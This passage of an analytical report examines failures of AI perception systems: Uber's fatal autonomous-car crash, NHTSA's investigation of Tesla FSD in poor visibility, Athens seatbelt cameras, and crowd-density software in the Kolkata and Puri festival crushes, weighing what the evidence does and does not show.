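Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and, with the firm braking assumed for the track tests, had to start braking 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software detected the danger at almost exactly that moment, so the one-second delay left too little time to stop.

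An ordinary detection test could have missed this failure. The system detected an object more than five seconds before the crash, so a test that checked only for detection would have counted a success. Dreossi and colleagues' method, which checks whether a simulated car breaks a safety rule, would have been more suitable, provided the simulations included pedestrians away from crossings.

The log is strong evidence of what the software did, but the software was not the only cause. The safety board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, which removed another chance to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

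### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of the crashes, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

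NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system now covers nine crashes and an estimated 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

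A late warning may be no better than none. A driver at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs a warning 3.2 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle. Without a warning, the driver may not realise that anything is wrong, because a car the software has missed does not appear on its display.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on it. The company concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that even the updated version fails to recognise poor visibility or warn drivers properly, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

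In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The method could help if the software loses detail in glare when it converts the sensor's signal into an ordinary picture. It could not recover detail if the sensor is saturated, and would probably help less with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

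It is not yet clear why Tesla's tests failed to prevent these crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA asked the company how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test data contained (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and misses, and the thresholds used. The answers could show whether any of these conditions was missing from the data or too rare in it. If there were plenty of examples and the test showed many misses, Tesla may have set the threshold too high or judged the system by an average that hid the misses.

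The agency also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. Such changes can make a system more pleasant to use but slower to react to real dangers. It further asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver can miss a silent yellow message even if the software recognises fog correctly.

In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, Tesla makes the opposite case, based on the size of its fleet. It says its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, far more than any test track could provide, and it must include plenty of fog and low sun. But the sample is useful only if someone can find the failures in it, and Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented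 it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting.

Late reports and redactions also make the public record less complete. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a review of late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. Hill and Parkinson (2026) write in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn.

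NHTSA's findings are stronger evidence than press reports because the agency has seen Tesla's records and found a pattern across several crashes. They still don't establish how much FSD raises the risk. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog, and NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but to compare crash rates in poor visibility, it would also need to know how many of those miles the cars drove in fog or glare.

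The investigation became an engineering analysis in March 2026, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still listed the case as an engineering analysis after a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about the cameras.

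### Dark shirts and empty seats in Athens

In 2026, traffic cameras in Athens mistook dark objects for phones, misread shadows, and reported passengers without seatbelts in empty seats, according to Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*. Some drivers' dark shirts also blended into the seatbelt strap. If the image shows no edge between shirt and strap, a better classifier may not help, but a different light source or camera might.

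The widely reported failure rate makes these problems look worse than they are. Leaked figures show about 13,000 citations in April and May, of which officers reviewed 5,500 and approved only 400. But 3,800 of the 5,100 rejections were speeding cases, which officers dropped because Greek law has no provision for measuring average speed. The other 1,300 were for offences such as phone and seatbelt use. Precision for those offences was at most 24%, or 400 out of 1,700, if none of the approved citations were for speeding.

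The government says it confirmed 2,453 citations between late March and late May and accepted 52 of drivers' 420 objections. These figures don't measure the software's precision, because officers had already removed many of its errors. The leaked and official totals also differ, and the small difference between the periods they cover doesn't easily explain the gap. Inadequate testing under varied light could plausibly explain the cameras' mistakes with shirts and shadows, but none of these figures measures how common those mistakes were.

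### Attributing the Kolkata crowd crush

On 17 October 2026, a crowd crush killed 19 people and injured 25 at the Chorbagan pandal in Kolkata, a temporary structure for the Durga Puja festival. Kolkata's police use software that analyses video from cameras across the city and raises an alert when a crowd becomes too dense. Within days, Mint connected the disaster with the weaknesses of crowd-density software, arguing that such systems lose track of heads when people are packed together and that rain, umbrellas and reflections make this worse.

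This is reasonable as a general description, since tightly packed people caused counting problems in the French trial, and rain and poor light impair many detectors. But Mint gives no evidence that the software was analysing a camera where people died, or that it underestimated the crowd density there.

Sharma, in *Rain, narrow exits, false alert*, reports that police reached different preliminary conclusions: there were too few police and guards, no clear plan for managing visitors, and narrow gates and approach roads. A sudden downpour made the crowd surge. Police also have a video of someone announcing that the structure was about to collapse, which may have started a rush for the exits. They have since arrested a member of the organising committee whom they accuse of making the announcement.

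A special investigation team led by a retired judge is concentrating on the exit, according to Hindustan Times' *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede*. The judge said the crush happened there rather than inside the pandal, and that the lights were dim. The exit path was about 7 feet (2.1 m) wide, and air-conditioning units and food stalls narrowed it further. Injured survivors and relatives of the victims said the emergency gate was locked.

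The width alone was a serious limit. At 4 people per square metre, the Australian guidance puts walking speed below 0.5 m per second, so the number of people leaving each second would be below

4 × 0.5 × 2.1 ≈ 4.

The obstructions would have reduced this further. Anyone with a tape measure could have found the problem before the festival, without a camera.

An accurate density alert might still have helped if it had come early enough for police to stop more people from entering, but it would have been much less useful once the announcement set off a rush. The festival draws large crowds every night, so an alert might have stayed on for hours. Someone would also have needed the authority and staff to act on it. In Paris, RATP found almost none of its correct density alerts useful.

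ETV Bharat's *Kolkata Stampede* (2026) reports that police could not find footage from 16 of about 32 cameras in and around the pandal. If those cameras were not working on the night, software would have had no pictures from them to analyse, and the fault would lie with the cameras rather than with image analysis. If they were working and the recordings disappeared afterwards, the loss affects the investigation but is not evidence of whether the software failed.

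Three people died in a crush at the Rath Yatra festival in Puri in June 2025, after two trucks drove into a gathering of about 1,500. Hindustan Times reviewed excerpts of the official inquiry's unpublished report and wrote in *Top cops were absent, AI surveillance failed* that only 123 of the 275 cameras planned for the control centre ever worked, and that its crowd-density analysis was missing altogether. The inquiry blamed both the control centre and the police. The failure was in installing and running the system, so it isn't evidence of how well density software copes with crowds.

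The Kolkata team has not yet reported. It has three months, until January 2027, which the judge has called very short for an investigation of this size. According to National Herald's *Kolkata stampede*, the team's evidence will include camera footage, visitors' phone videos and the police control room's logbook. The logbook may show whether anyone received a density alert that evening. To find out whether the software undercounted, investigators would also need its records for an exit camera and a count of the people in the same video.
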